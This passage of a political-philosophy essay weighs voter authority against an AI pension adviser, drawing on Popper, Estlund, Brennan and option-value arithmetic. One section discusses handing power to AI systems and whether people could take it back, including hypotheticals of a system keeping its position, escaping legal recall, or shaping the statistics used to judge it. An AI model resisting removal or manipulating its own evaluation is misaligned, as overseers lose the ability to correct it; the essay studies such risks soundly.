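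A law that gave the adviser permanent authority would fail the test, even if a majority had voted for it. Popper recognised that majorities can vote for unfair laws. In a passage of *The Open Society* reprinted in Club Troppo's *Rules for revolution and the use of force* (2010), he imagined people under six feet tall voting to make everyone taller pay all the taxes. He also wrote there that a democratic constitution should rule out only those changes in the law that would endanger its democratic character. A referendum that let the adviser set pensions until the next parliament met would pass the test, because that parliament could take the power back.

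Popper objected that proportional representation led to coalitions in which each party could blame the others, so voters held nobody responsible on election day. Many countries with coalition governments seem to hold their politicians to account well enough, but his worry applies fairly well to AI advice. A minister whose pension plan fails could blame the AI adviser, and the adviser's developer could blame the ministry's data. If voters are to judge a government by its results, the minister has to answer for any advice she took.

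### Democracy as an experiment

In Popper's account, citizens mostly judge governments. In *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson described how citizens also correct policies, often between elections. She took the idea from the American philosopher John Dewey, who treated political decisions as experiments. On this view, a law is a hypothesis about how to solve a public problem, and the government tests it by carrying it out. Officials then learn how it is working from votes, protests, petitions and newspaper reports.

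Anderson thought Dewey's model could explain why complaints after a vote are useful, which Condorcet's jury theorem could not. If a majority of a million voters is almost certainly right, as the theorem implies, people who lost the vote should conclude that they were mistaken and stop complaining. In Dewey's model, the majority may learn from their complaints that its policy is failing.

Anderson's main example was community forestry in South Asia, where governments had let village groups manage local woodland. Men dominated the groups, although women gathered most of the firewood and fodder. The men made rules without knowing what the women knew about the forest or how far the women would have to walk when part of it closed. Barrett's advice that countries treat reforms as hypotheses leaves open who will report the results. Anderson's answer is that the people who bear the consequences are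 often the only ones who know them.

This is a reason to listen to citizens, whoever draws up the plan. If plan A pushed casual workers into debt, they would know long before the debt showed up in the ministry's statistics, and an AI system could read their complaints faster than any committee of parliament. But somebody must also have a reason to act on the complaints, and elections give ministers that reason. A system with permanent authority might act on them if its developers had trained it to, but citizens could do nothing if it didn't.

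### What waiting is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why it is valuable to be able to undo a decision. They considered a government deciding whether to develop a wild area that could not be restored afterwards, without knowing how much people would value the wilderness in future. They showed that if better information is coming, even a risk-neutral government should require more than a positive expected benefit before it builds, because building now removes the chance to use that information.

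The same reasoning applies to handing a decision to an AI system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that parliament could let the adviser set pension policy for ten years. The handover will either gain the country 10 a year or lose it 10 a year, with equal odds, and the first year shows which. If parliament can't revoke the handover, the country gains or loses 100 in total, so the handover is worth 0 on average. If parliament can revoke it, the first year is still worth 0 on average, but the country keeps the system for the other nine years only if it works. That happens half the time and brings in 90, so the revocable handover is worth 45 on average.

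Waiting may be just as good. If a neighbouring country tries the system first, parliament can watch for a year and then adopt it for nine years if it works, which is also worth 45. But if nobody can learn anything without trying the system, waiting is worth 0, because a year later parliament faces the same gamble.

The next table changes the odds that the system works and keeps everything else the same.

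| Chance that the system works | Irrevocable handover | Revocable handover | Waiting a year, if the answer becomes known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −80 | 1 | 9 |
| 50% | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| 75% | 50 | 72.5 | 67.5 |
| 95% | 90 | 94.5 | 85.5 |

The possible gain and loss are equal here, so under the earlier threshold rule a risk-neutral citizen would hand over the decision permanently if she were more than 50 per cent sure of the system. If she could learn the answer by waiting, she should be about 91 per cent sure before giving up that chance. If the handover is revocable and the only way to learn is to try it, she should support it once she is a little more than 9 per cent sure.

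In this example, the power to revoke adds 45 when the odds are even and only 4.5 when the system is 95 per cent likely to work, so the less sure people are, the more they should want that power. The gain comes from being able to reverse the decision, though, not from voting. It is a strong reason not to give an AI permanent authority, but no reason to reject an AI's advice on one plan that parliament can repeal. For a sceptic, it supports a trial that parliament can end. A citizen who gives the system a 10 per cent chance of success, and has no way to learn more by waiting, should still agree to try it for a year.

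The figures depend on how quickly the country learns whether the system works. If that took nine years, the revocable handover would be worth only 5. Pension reforms are slow to show their effects, so a trial of the adviser would do better to begin with decisions that show theirs soon, such as how to word the letters that remind people to save. The figures also depend on the loss from going back. If it were 20, the revocable handover would be worth 35.

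### Votes that nobody can take back

Democracies also make choices they can't undo. For example, voters may approve a dam that permanently floods a valley. Popper pointed out that free voters have even chosen a dictatorship, though he thought such a choice unlikely. He observed that most constitutions allow it because they let a majority of two thirds or three quarters change nearly anything. He believed that no majority, however large, should have the right to give up the power to dismiss a government.

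Pension votes can be hard to reverse for more ordinary reasons. Suppose a majority wants to replace the state pension with private investment accounts, and the adviser recommends raising the contribution rate by one percentage point instead. Parliament could lower the rate the following year. But once workers own their accounts, they will fight any attempt to put the money back into a common fund. Here a citizen who cares about keeping options open has a reason to side with the adviser.

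Rejecting advice can be irreversible too. If voters turn down a sea wall the adviser recommended and a storm floods the town, the next election can't bring back the people who drowned. The argument from reversibility depends on what each plan does, so a defender of the vote can't assume it will always favour her side. But she could ask for a review date in whichever plan the country adopts, so that parliament has to look at the results and either renew the plan or let it lapse.

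### Whether voters notice mistakes

In the example, one year's trial showed everyone whether the system worked. Real voters have to judge, and they may judge badly. Let *p* be the chance that the system works and *q* the chance that the voters' verdict after a year is correct. If the country always follows the verdict, it gains 90 when voters rightly drop a bad system and loses 90 when they wrongly drop a good one. The power to revoke then adds:

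90 × (1 − *p*) × *q* − 90 × *p* × (1 − *q*) = 90 × (*q* − *p*)

With even odds and voters who are right 75 per cent of the time, it adds 22.5 instead of 45. If voters are right half of the time, it adds nothing. So Popper does need to assume something about voters, though less than other defences of democracy do. Voters must be better than chance at recognising failure after the fact, but they need not foresee a policy's effects.

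Popper thought voters could judge a government, and he quoted Pericles, who told the Athenians that although only a few people can originate a policy, everyone can judge it. He accepted that voters often misjudge, but thought that people who had lived under a government were at least somewhat qualified to judge it.

But judging a past policy also requires estimating what would have happened under the alternative. Disappointing incomes under D don't show what incomes would have been under A, so voters might dismiss the government for a slump that would have been worse under A. Someone who doubts the adviser's estimate of the $1,000 gap should have similar doubts about the voters' verdict ten years later.

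*Democracy for Realists* (2016), by the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, collects evidence that voters often make this mistake. Their most famous case is a series of shark attacks that killed four people in New Jersey in July 1916. President Woodrow Wilson could hardly have prevented the attacks, but they estimated that he lost about three percentage points in the beach counties that November. They also found that voters punish presidents for droughts and floods. They estimated that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore, the vice-president, in 2000 because their states had been too dry or too wet. Voters also gave more weight to income growth shortly before an election than to growth over the whole term.

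In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2018), Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall challenged the shark finding. They examined fatal shark attacks in the United States from 1872 to 2012 and found little sign that the attacks lost the president's party votes. They also showed that the New Jersey result depended on choices such as which counties to treat as beach counties. Achen and Bartels defended the finding in a reply. One election in one small state is weak evidence, and the larger data set seems a better guide, but Fowler and Hall's study does not settle the claims about rainfall and income.

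Other research suggests that voters notice some things and miss others. John Gasper and Andrew Reeves, in *Make It Rain?* (2011), found that voters punish presidents for severe weather but respond much more strongly to whether the president grants a governor's request for disaster aid, which is a sensible basis for judging a president. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), found that voters reward governments for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, although they estimated that a dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Voters can see relief more easily than damage that was prevented.

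This pattern suits Popper's purpose better than it suits the pension case. He wanted institutions that stop a bad ruler from doing too much harm, and people can see that soldiers are arresting journalists or that pensions have stopped arriving without working out what would have happened otherwise. But voters will probably not notice a loss of $1,000 a year compared with a plan nobody tried, whether their own plan caused it or the adviser's. Official statisticians or a second AI system could estimate the loss and publish the figure before an election. If the adviser's own figures were the only ones, voters would be relying on it to judge its own plan.

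### A handover with conditions

Writers on AI have recently debated handing over much more than pension policy. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions. He expects future systems to be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and able to decide faster when events move quickly. He thinks it plausible that democratic participation has only instrumental value. He is mostly concerned with very large-scale moral questions, such as how to treat digital minds and what to do with the resources of space.

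He doesn't propose to hand over power now. People would first need strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims. The systems would also have to be good at moral philosophy, willing to change their minds, stable in their preferences and much more intelligent than us. Finally, they would have to show good judgement in smaller matters, such as running a company, and then advise people on important decisions for a time before taking over any of them.

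He does not think advice should be the permanent arrangement, for two reasons besides speed. If the systems judge better than people, a human veto will usually replace a better decision with a worse one, as would happen if a beginner could veto the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. People would also ignore the advice that mattered most, because the errors they have not yet corrected are the ones they are least willing to correct.

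The chess example works partly because anyone can see who won the game, and Carlsen has won a great many. In the notation above, the beginner's *q* is far below Carlsen's *p*, so a veto does harm. Similar reasoning might explain why anyone would want an irreversible handover. Forethought interviewed the author on a podcast, and the summary lists among the topics whether people should be able to take control back or should "tie ourselves to the mast", like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. If a country is 95 per cent sure that a system works and its voters' verdicts are right only 80 per cent of the time, always acting on those verdicts would leave it 13.5 worse off.

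But after one bad report of that quality, sensible voters would still be about 83 per cent sure that the system works, and they would keep it. A power to revoke does no harm if people use it only when the evidence outweighs their earlier confidence. The case for giving up that power therefore needs the further claim that voters would overreact. The work of Achen and Bartels gives this claim some support, but the case also needs 95 per cent confidence in the system, which a country could justify only with a long record.

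The essay favours reversibility if the handover happens early, and suggests a legal process, something like a constitutional convention, by which humans could take power back. It also makes its own symmetry argument. Critics say that people shouldn't give AI systems power until they are sure, because they could not undo it. The essay replies that one could equally say that leaving power with humans is irreversible. That is not quite true, because humans can hold power for a while and then hand it over. The essay argues that it isn't obvious why starting with humans and perhaps passing power to AI is less risky than starting with AI and perhaps passing it back. It notes that humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods.

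The two sequences are equally risky only if each transfer is equally likely to succeed when people want it. Suppose the system in the example has an even chance of working, and if it turns out badly there is one chance in three that parliament can't remove it. The revocable handover is then worth 30 instead of 45. If a bad system could always keep its position, the handover would be worth 0, the same as an irrevocable one. The relevant chance is the one for bad systems, and a good system that willingly gave up power would provide little evidence about it. A human government may also refuse to hand over power, and Popper's whole theory is about such governments.

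Readers who commented on the essay at Forethought raised a related concern. One argued that the companies and states that control AI systems can rewrite them completely, which nobody can yet do to a human official, so whoever gained that control after a handover would capture every institution at once. The author answered that he supports only handovers to wise and virtuous systems, and that a system under a giant corporation's influence presumably wouldn't qualify. The critic replied that the controllers could make a system virtuous in order to encourage a handover, then seize it afterwards.

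The critic seems to be right about this, because the essay's conditions mostly describe the system at the handover, while the danger lies in what somebody might do to it later. The essay proposes requiring the leading systems from several companies to agree on a plan before anyone acts, which would make capture harder. But the critic thought a conspiracy could manipulate them all, because only a few companies control them. The critic's further claim, that capture is close to certain given enough time, would also apply to human governments, which have survived many attempts at capture.

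Another commenter said that the main difficulty was verifying that a system would remain safe forever. If the handover is revocable, people need only verify that the system is safe enough for now and that they could still stop it. One reader posted an AI-generated critique under the essay, arguing that people could not stop it because no legal process could force systems that were vastly more intelligent than people and controlled the infrastructure to give up power. That objection is strong for the superintelligent systems the author has in mind, but very weak for a program that forecasts household incomes.

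### Whether people could take the power back

*Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo 2026) distinguishes handing over decisions from handing over trust. People hand over decisions when AI systems decide on their own, or do so in effect. They hand over trust when the systems could seriously harm them and they rely on the systems not to. A law that let the AI adviser set contribution rates, while letting parliament switch it off at any time, would hand over decisions but little trust.

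The line between taking an AI's advice and handing decisions over to it is also unclear. One reader of *Types of Handoff to AIs* remarked that a president who made every decision himself, but based them all on an AI's briefings, might in effect have handed those decisions over. Such a president could legally ignore the briefings, but would find it hard to do so with nothing else to go on. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that AI systems might one day return decisions to humans, and that people should therefore not dismantle their own decision-making institutions. The same advice is useful on a smaller scale. A pension ministry, for example, can keep the option of dropping its AI adviser by employing a few economists who can draw up a plan without it.

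*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines whether such a power could survive if the system were far more capable than its overseers. Rost proposes six tests for any arrangement that gives an AI authority, including whether people can hold the AI accountable, whether they can correct it or shut it down, and whether its powers stay within their limits. He applies them to a hypothetical superintelligent system with nearly every safeguard a democrat could want. The constitution confines it to one domain, human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and its authority lapses unless they renew it periodically. He also assumes the system at least tries to do its job.

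Rost finds that the checks would weaken together. A central bank may explain itself badly and still have to answer to a parliament that can judge whether inflation is on target and replace the bank's governor. With a radically more capable system, every check would depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate what the system does. If they lost that ability, they would not know when to use their power to shut it down. Rost finds structural failures on four of the six tests. He thinks better institutions might fix two of them, the system's tendency to acquire more powers and the danger of relying on a single authority. The other two, public justification and freedom from domination, would in his view need new political theory.

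Past policies are hard to judge, and the record of a very capable AI system would be even harder. On one account of legitimacy, which Rost takes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, people can obey an authority whose reasoning they can't follow if its record shows that obeying serves them well. They can judge that record only by comparing it with a credible estimate of what would have happened otherwise. A very capable system would change so much that this comparison would be extremely hard, and it could also anticipate and shape the statistics people use to judge it.

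Rost notices that his tests come from democratic theory, so a critic may suspect that they rule out AI authority from the start. He answers that they give mixed results for existing institutions, which rigged tests would not. He also treats failing any one test as enough to reject a proposal, while admitting that existing institutions don't pass all six perfectly. A citizen who applied that standard only to the AI would be making the kind of one-sided demand that the symmetry objection attacks.

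Rost's findings about superintelligence don't carry over directly to a pension adviser. Parliament can hire economists who understand what the adviser is estimating, much as legislators can follow the work of a central bank. But Rost also describes how limited powers tend to grow. Legislators who see a system do well may give it further tasks, each by a democratic vote. A crisis may push it beyond its mandate, and if it succeeds, legislators will probably approve what it did afterwards. Problems also overlap, so a system that sets pensions could do its job better with a say over taxes and retirement ages.

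A similar change could happen without any new law. If the ministry replaced the adviser with a more capable version every year, parliament might renew the adviser's authority in 2040 in the same words it had used in 2030, when nobody was left who could tell whether the adviser's decisions were good. Rost's requirement of periodic renewal would help only if each renewal tested the overseers as well as the system. Parliament could ask its own economists to find errors planted in the adviser's work, and let the authority lapse if they missed too many.

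## Who bears the burden of proof

Parliament can repeal a bad pension plan later, but the government has to enact A or D now, and the evidence may not show which is better. Judges often face the same difficulty. Suppose a lender sues for an unpaid debt, the borrower says she repaid it in cash, and the judge can't tell who is lying. The judge has to decide anyway, so the law assigns the burden of proof to one party in advance, and that party loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

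A defender of democracy can say that anyone who would override the vote bears the burden of proving that the AI's recommendation is better, and that the voters' choice stands until then. This seems to supply what the humility defence was missing. She doesn't have to claim that the voters are wise, and every doubt about the AI's advice now helps her side.

How much the burden of proof helps depends on the standard of proof, or how strong the proof has to be. Civil courts in England and America usually require only that a claim be more likely than not. Under that standard the burden matters only in an exact tie, so the citizen who ended up 67 per cent sure of A would have to accept A. If the standard were 90 per cent, she could keep D. To meet that higher standard on the same assumptions, the adviser would have to report a gain of about $2,870, or report a gain of $1,000 with its typical error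 reduced from $1,000 to about $530.

But the same standard would protect A if D's supporters bore the burden. The citizen is only 33 per cent sure that D is better, so they would fail to prove their case and the government would enact A. Whenever her confidence in A is between 10 and 90 per cent, the side that bears the burden loses. More doubt moves her towards 50 per cent and so helps whichever side doesn't bear the burden, but it gives her no reason to place the burden on one side rather than the other. The defender needs a separate reason to place it on the adviser's supporters. The defender might say that the burden falls on whoever proposes a change, on whoever claims superior knowledge, or on whoever claims power over other people.

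### Proposing a change and claiming to know

Placing the burden of proof on whoever proposes a change restates the default reply in legal terms, and it has the same limits. The burden falls on the voters when they want something new, and the rule doesn't settle the matter when A and D are both new and the government has to enact one of them.

Placing the burden of proof on whoever claims superior knowledge looks more promising, because the $1,000 figure is such a claim. *Political Authority and Expertise* notes that political decisions often concern complex issues on which sufficiently robust expertise isn't available. *Authority and Expertise* argues that, if some widely accepted conjectures about politics in pluralistic communities are correct, citizens normally either have no reason to make a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different experts. So the adviser's supporters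 will often fail to prove that it knows best.

This settles what to believe, since people can suspend judgement about an unproven claim, but it doesn't settle what a government should do when it has to enact a plan. Anyone who supports D because it will leave households better off is also claiming to know something, and has to prove it too. A defender who says only that nobody knows has no such claim to prove, but she hasn't yet given a reason to enact D.

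### "What makes you boss?"

Liberals presume that people may live as they see fit, so the burden of proof falls on anyone who claims power over them. Superior knowledge alone doesn't meet that burden. Estlund calls the inference from knowing best to being entitled to rule the expert/boss fallacy.

Estlund developed the point in a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in Cato Unbound (2006), the libertarian Cato Institute's online magazine. Caplan had argued that voters hold systematically biased beliefs about economics. Estlund replied that it wouldn't follow that economists should get more votes unless we added that whoever knows best may make and enforce laws. But then we could settle whether Catholics had a right to rule just by deciding whether they were correct, and if Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide. He thought the argument was no better with economists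 in place of Catholics, and the same seems true of a ministry with a good forecasting system.

Estlund thought expertise could justify authority only if the claim to expertise was generally acceptable, which is the test behind his demographic objection. He conjectured that no comparison between those who know and those who don't would pass this test.

Unlike the rule about change, this one doesn't depend on a country's current arrangements. In his 2019 paper, Estlund treats symmetrical subjection as the baseline even where experts already rule. In a neighbouring country whose experts have always set pensions, the experts would therefore bear the burden of proof, even if people were used to them. The same would be true after twenty years of routine AI advice.

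The rule is harder to apply to an elected government that follows the adviser once. If a citizen asks the ministers what makes them boss, they can answer that she and her neighbours elected them, and that the law lets them enact either plan. They don't have to base their power on the adviser's knowledge. She can still complain that they asked for the voters' decision and then ignored it. A law that gave the adviser standing authority would be harder to defend, because nobody would have elected whoever controlled the system. Estlund points out that power can also be unequal when some people are less subject to the laws than others, and his example is officials from a colonising state who have extra power in a colony. The staff of a foreign developer, who could shape a country's pensions without paying into them, would be in a similar position.

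### The majority as boss

Caplan argued in *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that majorities often vote to boss other people about. On his view, a panel of economists that blocks a tariff is mainly preventing the majority from bossing consumers. He added that if it is arrogant to boss people because one knows better, bossing them without knowing better must be more arrogant.

In *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund granted that a majority bosses people just as much as a panel of economists would. He said that some bosses could justify their authority, but that "because I know best" was not a good answer. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that it was a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He suspected that defending democracy by general acceptability was close to circular. If general acceptability did not mean popularity, he argued, many of the public's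 economic views might themselves be unreasonable. He asked how wrong a majority could be before Estlund would call it unfit to be boss.

Suppose 55 per cent of the voters chose D. The other 45 per cent will also have to pay into it, and if the adviser is right, their households will be $1,000 a year poorer on average. The majority claims power over them, so the rule puts a burden on the majority as well. If D requires everyone to contribute 10 per cent of their wages and A requires only 8 per cent, a person who objects to compulsion as such has a reason to demand a stronger justification for D.

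Brennan (2011) argues in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* that nobody has a basic right to decide for others. A vote gives a citizen a say over other people as well as herself, so even this tiny share of power needs a justification.

Brennan's argument begins with three juries. One ignores the evidence, another reasons from wishful thinking and conspiracy theories, and a third convicts a man because he is a Muslim. Enforcing any of these verdicts would be unjust. From this Brennan infers what he calls the competence principle, that it is unjust to deprive people of life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their life prospects significantly, through a decision made by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body, or made in an incompetent or unreasonable way. Elections have such effects, so he concludes that citizens have a right to a competent electorate, and that universal suffrage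 violates it.

The principle concerns how people decide, not whether they are right. Brennan imagines a doctor who lets a witchdoctor choose a drug by reading the letters in a bowl of alphabet soup. The doctor has wronged the patient even if the drug works. So the adviser's $1,000 figure can't show that the voters violated the principle, because they may have studied the evidence carefully and still chosen the worse plan. It would be different if most of them had voted for D because they thought A would abolish pensions.

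The principle also applies to each decision separately. A court can't defend an irrational verdict by saying that most juries do well, and likewise democracies' good general record wouldn't excuse a careless vote on pensions. But the ministry would have to meet the same demand. If it has tested the adviser only on forecasts of elections and share prices, a citizen could complain that the ministry chose her pension by a method nobody has shown to be reliable for pensions.

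Brennan thinks he avoids the expert/boss fallacy because he claims only that incompetent people should not be bosses, not that experts should be. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* similarly argues that reasonable people could reject a procedure that raises the power of experts but not one that reduces the power of the ignorant.

This distinction is weaker than it looks, because taking power from some people gives more to the rest. If an exam excludes 40 of 100 voters, each of the other 60 goes from one hundredth of the vote to one sixtieth, and together they make laws for 40 people who have no say. They should be able to justify that power. In the pension case, proof that the voters were incompetent would weaken their claim to impose D, but it would not show that the adviser or its developer may impose A.

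### Replies to Brennan

Brennan accepts, for the sake of argument, that a voter exam would be unjust because reasonable people disagree about where competence begins. He replies that voting ages have the same fault. A bright 17-year-old can't vote and a foolish adult can, yet few people consider this a grave injustice. He argues that an exam would be about as unjust as a voting age, whereas universal suffrage is about as unjust as enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries, so a country that has to choose should choose the exam. The argument depends on how closely real electorates resemble the bad juries. Brennan cites research on voters' biases but doesn't try to prove the resemblance, and he admits that nobody knows how well officials would run an exam. An exam also differs from a voting age in that some adults might never pass it, while everyone outgrows a voting age.

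Other critics question what competence means or whether an exam would secure it. Moraro (2018), in *Against Epistocracy*, argues that Brennan confuses competent voters with trustworthy ones, and that epistocracy may not reduce people's risk of harm. Bøyum, in *The Democratic Duty to Educate Oneself*, accepts the right to a competent electorate but considers voter exams illegitimate, because he thinks reasonable citizens could not agree on any notion of political competence. He also thinks citizens have a duty to educate themselves. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* argues that the competence voters need depends on how much is at stake, and opposes restricting the vote because doing so can't guarantee a competent decision.

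In *How to Vote Competently*, Oprea and Stephens set a lower standard. Just as a minimally competent chess player makes legal moves and doesn't overturn the board, a competent citizen votes for candidates who will keep the democracy going. Anyone who voted for A or D would pass. Brennan could answer that a surgeon who follows the hospital's rules may still be a bad surgeon. Their standard seems about right for choosing who governs, but it doesn't help the 45 per cent who want to know whether the majority took any care over their pensions.

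Bøyum's objection, like Kogelmann's doubts about voters' motives, is weaker when the alternative to the voters is a forecasting system and everyone agrees that household income is the goal. But if the adviser had to weigh the incomes of the old against those of the young, citizens would disagree about what counted as a good answer, and Bøyum's objection would apply again.

### An objection to every government

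Estlund lets one reasonable suspicion defeat a claim to rule, which raises the question whether any claim could survive. Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, thinks that none could. He proposes what he calls the viability constraint, that an objection to a political system is sound only if it would not also rule out every other plausible system. (An anarchist would reject this, because he thinks that no government is legitimate.)

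Mulligan then turns the demographic objection against democracy. Citing Caplan's research, he says that voters tend to underestimate the benefits of markets, foreign trade and saving labour, and to be too pessimistic about the economy. A reasonable person could think that these biases outweigh the wisdom of crowds, which is all Estlund's test requires. Estlund also allows objections based on faults that nobody can test for or even describe. Since American democracy repeatedly denied people the vote, Mulligan says, one could equally conjecture that it now excludes others whose votes would improve its decisions. He considers this a bad argument but thinks Estlund is committed to it.

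Estlund anticipated this problem and answered that unequal rule carries "an extra burden of justification". He argues that unequal suffrage makes some people formally and permanently subject to others, which goes beyond losing a particular vote under majority rule. If nobody can justify this further subjection, the default is to do without it. Mulligan replies that the natural default is then anarchy, because a democratic majority can coerce people as severely as any other ruler. He also objects that citizens already live under officials they don't control, such as the staff of American federal agencies, who write binding rules and need not follow the public's comments on them.

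Mulligan is right that democracy needs justification too. But a person can consistently hold that all power needs a justification and that unequal power needs a further one. Anarchy isn't an option in the pension case either, since the government will enforce A or D. The agencies are a better example for him, although Congress can change their powers more easily than it could change those of a ruler with permanent authority. His argument therefore doesn't remove the extra burden for anyone who already thinks that people should have equal power over one another. It does show that the burden can't come from the mere possibility that a ruler has hidden faults.

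Mulligan wants a stricter definition of a reasonable objection, one that requires some evidence, though not decisive evidence. A citizen who suspects that the adviser has a flaw she can't describe would not have a reasonable objection. She would have one if she pointed out that the adviser had picked A as the best of twenty untested plans. The same standard would apply to a complaint that the voters must have been prejudiced.

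### What a 90 per cent standard implies

A standard of proof implies a judgement about the harm of a wrong decision relative to the benefit of a right one. Under the earlier threshold rule, a citizen who demands a confidence of *p* in A is treating the loss from a wrong override as *p*/(1 − *p*) times the gain from a right one. That is nine times the gain at 90 per cent, 19 times at 95 per cent and 99 times at 99 per cent. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only if it is more than about 91 per cent sure.

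So a defender who wants 90 per cent certainty before anyone overrides the vote must think a wrong override would do nine times as much harm as a right one would do good. That might be true of a law that gave the adviser permanent authority, but it is hard to believe of a choice between two pension plans that parliament can amend. If she thinks the harm would be much less than nine times the good and still insists on 90 per cent, she is relying on a cost she hasn't named or counting one twice. For example, if she has already included the expense of switching in the loss from A, she can't cite it again to demand a higher standard of A's supporters.

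Even after she has counted every disadvantage, including any that come from caution about risk, the burden of proof can do more than break exact ties. Courts often place it on the party with better access to the evidence, so that nobody wins by withholding it. The pension ministry can open the adviser's records and commission tests, and the voters can't. If the voters had to prove that the adviser was unreliable, the ministry could win by publishing nothing. This is a good reason to put the burden on the ministry, but it would apply equally to a party that campaigned for D and hid its costings. It also becomes weaker once independent economists can inspect everything.

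A burden of proof can also guard against biased judges. Ministers who want to enact A may say that they are 90 per cent sure when their evidence supports only 70 per cent. A parliament that knows this can require them to claim more certainty than it needs. But it would be correcting for a particular bias, and it would have to do the same for a party leader who was sure that D was better.

### What equality adds

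The claim that unequal power needs a justification, and that equal power needs much less or none, does put a burden on the adviser's supporters in particular. If people have a complaint when others rule them on unequal terms, they have it even when the override works, whereas the country suffers harm from error only if the override was a mistake.

The citizen in the earlier example values an equal vote at $300 a year for the average household, whatever the result. Without the $300, she needed to be 40 per cent sure of A, because a right override brought an average gain of about $440 and a wrong one an average loss of about $290. Including the $300 reduces the gain to about $140 and raises the loss to about $590, so she now needs to be 81 per cent sure.

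| Value placed on not overriding an equal vote | Confidence in A required |
|---|---|
| $0 | 40% |
| $100 | 54% |
| $200 | 67% |
| $300 | 81% |
| $400 | 95% |
| more than $440 | no confidence is enough |

The citizens in the table all have the same evidence, doubts and stakes. They require different amounts of proof only because they value equality to different degrees.

A price in dollars may misrepresent what Estlund calls a right. He doesn't give the right a price, but he also doubts that it can be absolute, since a system that protected it might perform disastrously. He finds the same difficulty in other defences of democracy. Some philosophers base democracy on a claim against social hierarchy, and John Rawls gave equal basic liberties priority over other social benefits. In each case one can ask why that form of equality is worth keeping if an unequal system would produce far more just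 laws. Estlund sees two possible answers. Democrats could show that equality matters more than the better laws, or that democratic arrangements make good enough laws. He thinks they may need both.

### If the adviser's supporters could prove their case

The defender may answer that her case still depends on humility. She accepts that equality puts the burden of proof on the adviser's supporters, but says that they could meet it by proving that A is better. They haven't, because nobody can be sure that it is.

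This is correct for some citizens, including the one who puts the value at $300. Brennan similarly concedes that no reasonable person could object to a voter exam if indisputable evidence showed that it separated competent from incompetent voters. But uncertainty gives these citizens a reason to keep D only because they already think that an override must meet a higher standard.

On Estlund's view, the defender might be certain that A is better and still think it wrong for experts to impose it, because her neighbours reasonably reject the experts' claim to know. If so, being more modest about her own judgement would make no difference. Her neighbours also disagree about D, which 45 per cent of them voted against, so she still needs to appeal to equality to explain why the majority may impose its plan and the experts may not.

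She also has to say what would count as proof. No one can observe household incomes under both plans, so if she asks for that, the adviser's supporters can never meet the burden, and it is misleading to say only that they have not met it yet. If she accepts trials and a record of good forecasts, she should expect the supporters to meet it on some questions before others, perhaps on the wording of reminder letters long before national reforms. On the earlier assumptions, the citizen who values an equal vote at $300 should switch to A once the adviser's typical error falls below about $760. If the error fell to $100, her revised estimate would be about $960. Someone who would still refuse A at that point must value an equal vote at more than $960 a year per household, so her refusal never depended on her doubts about the adviser.
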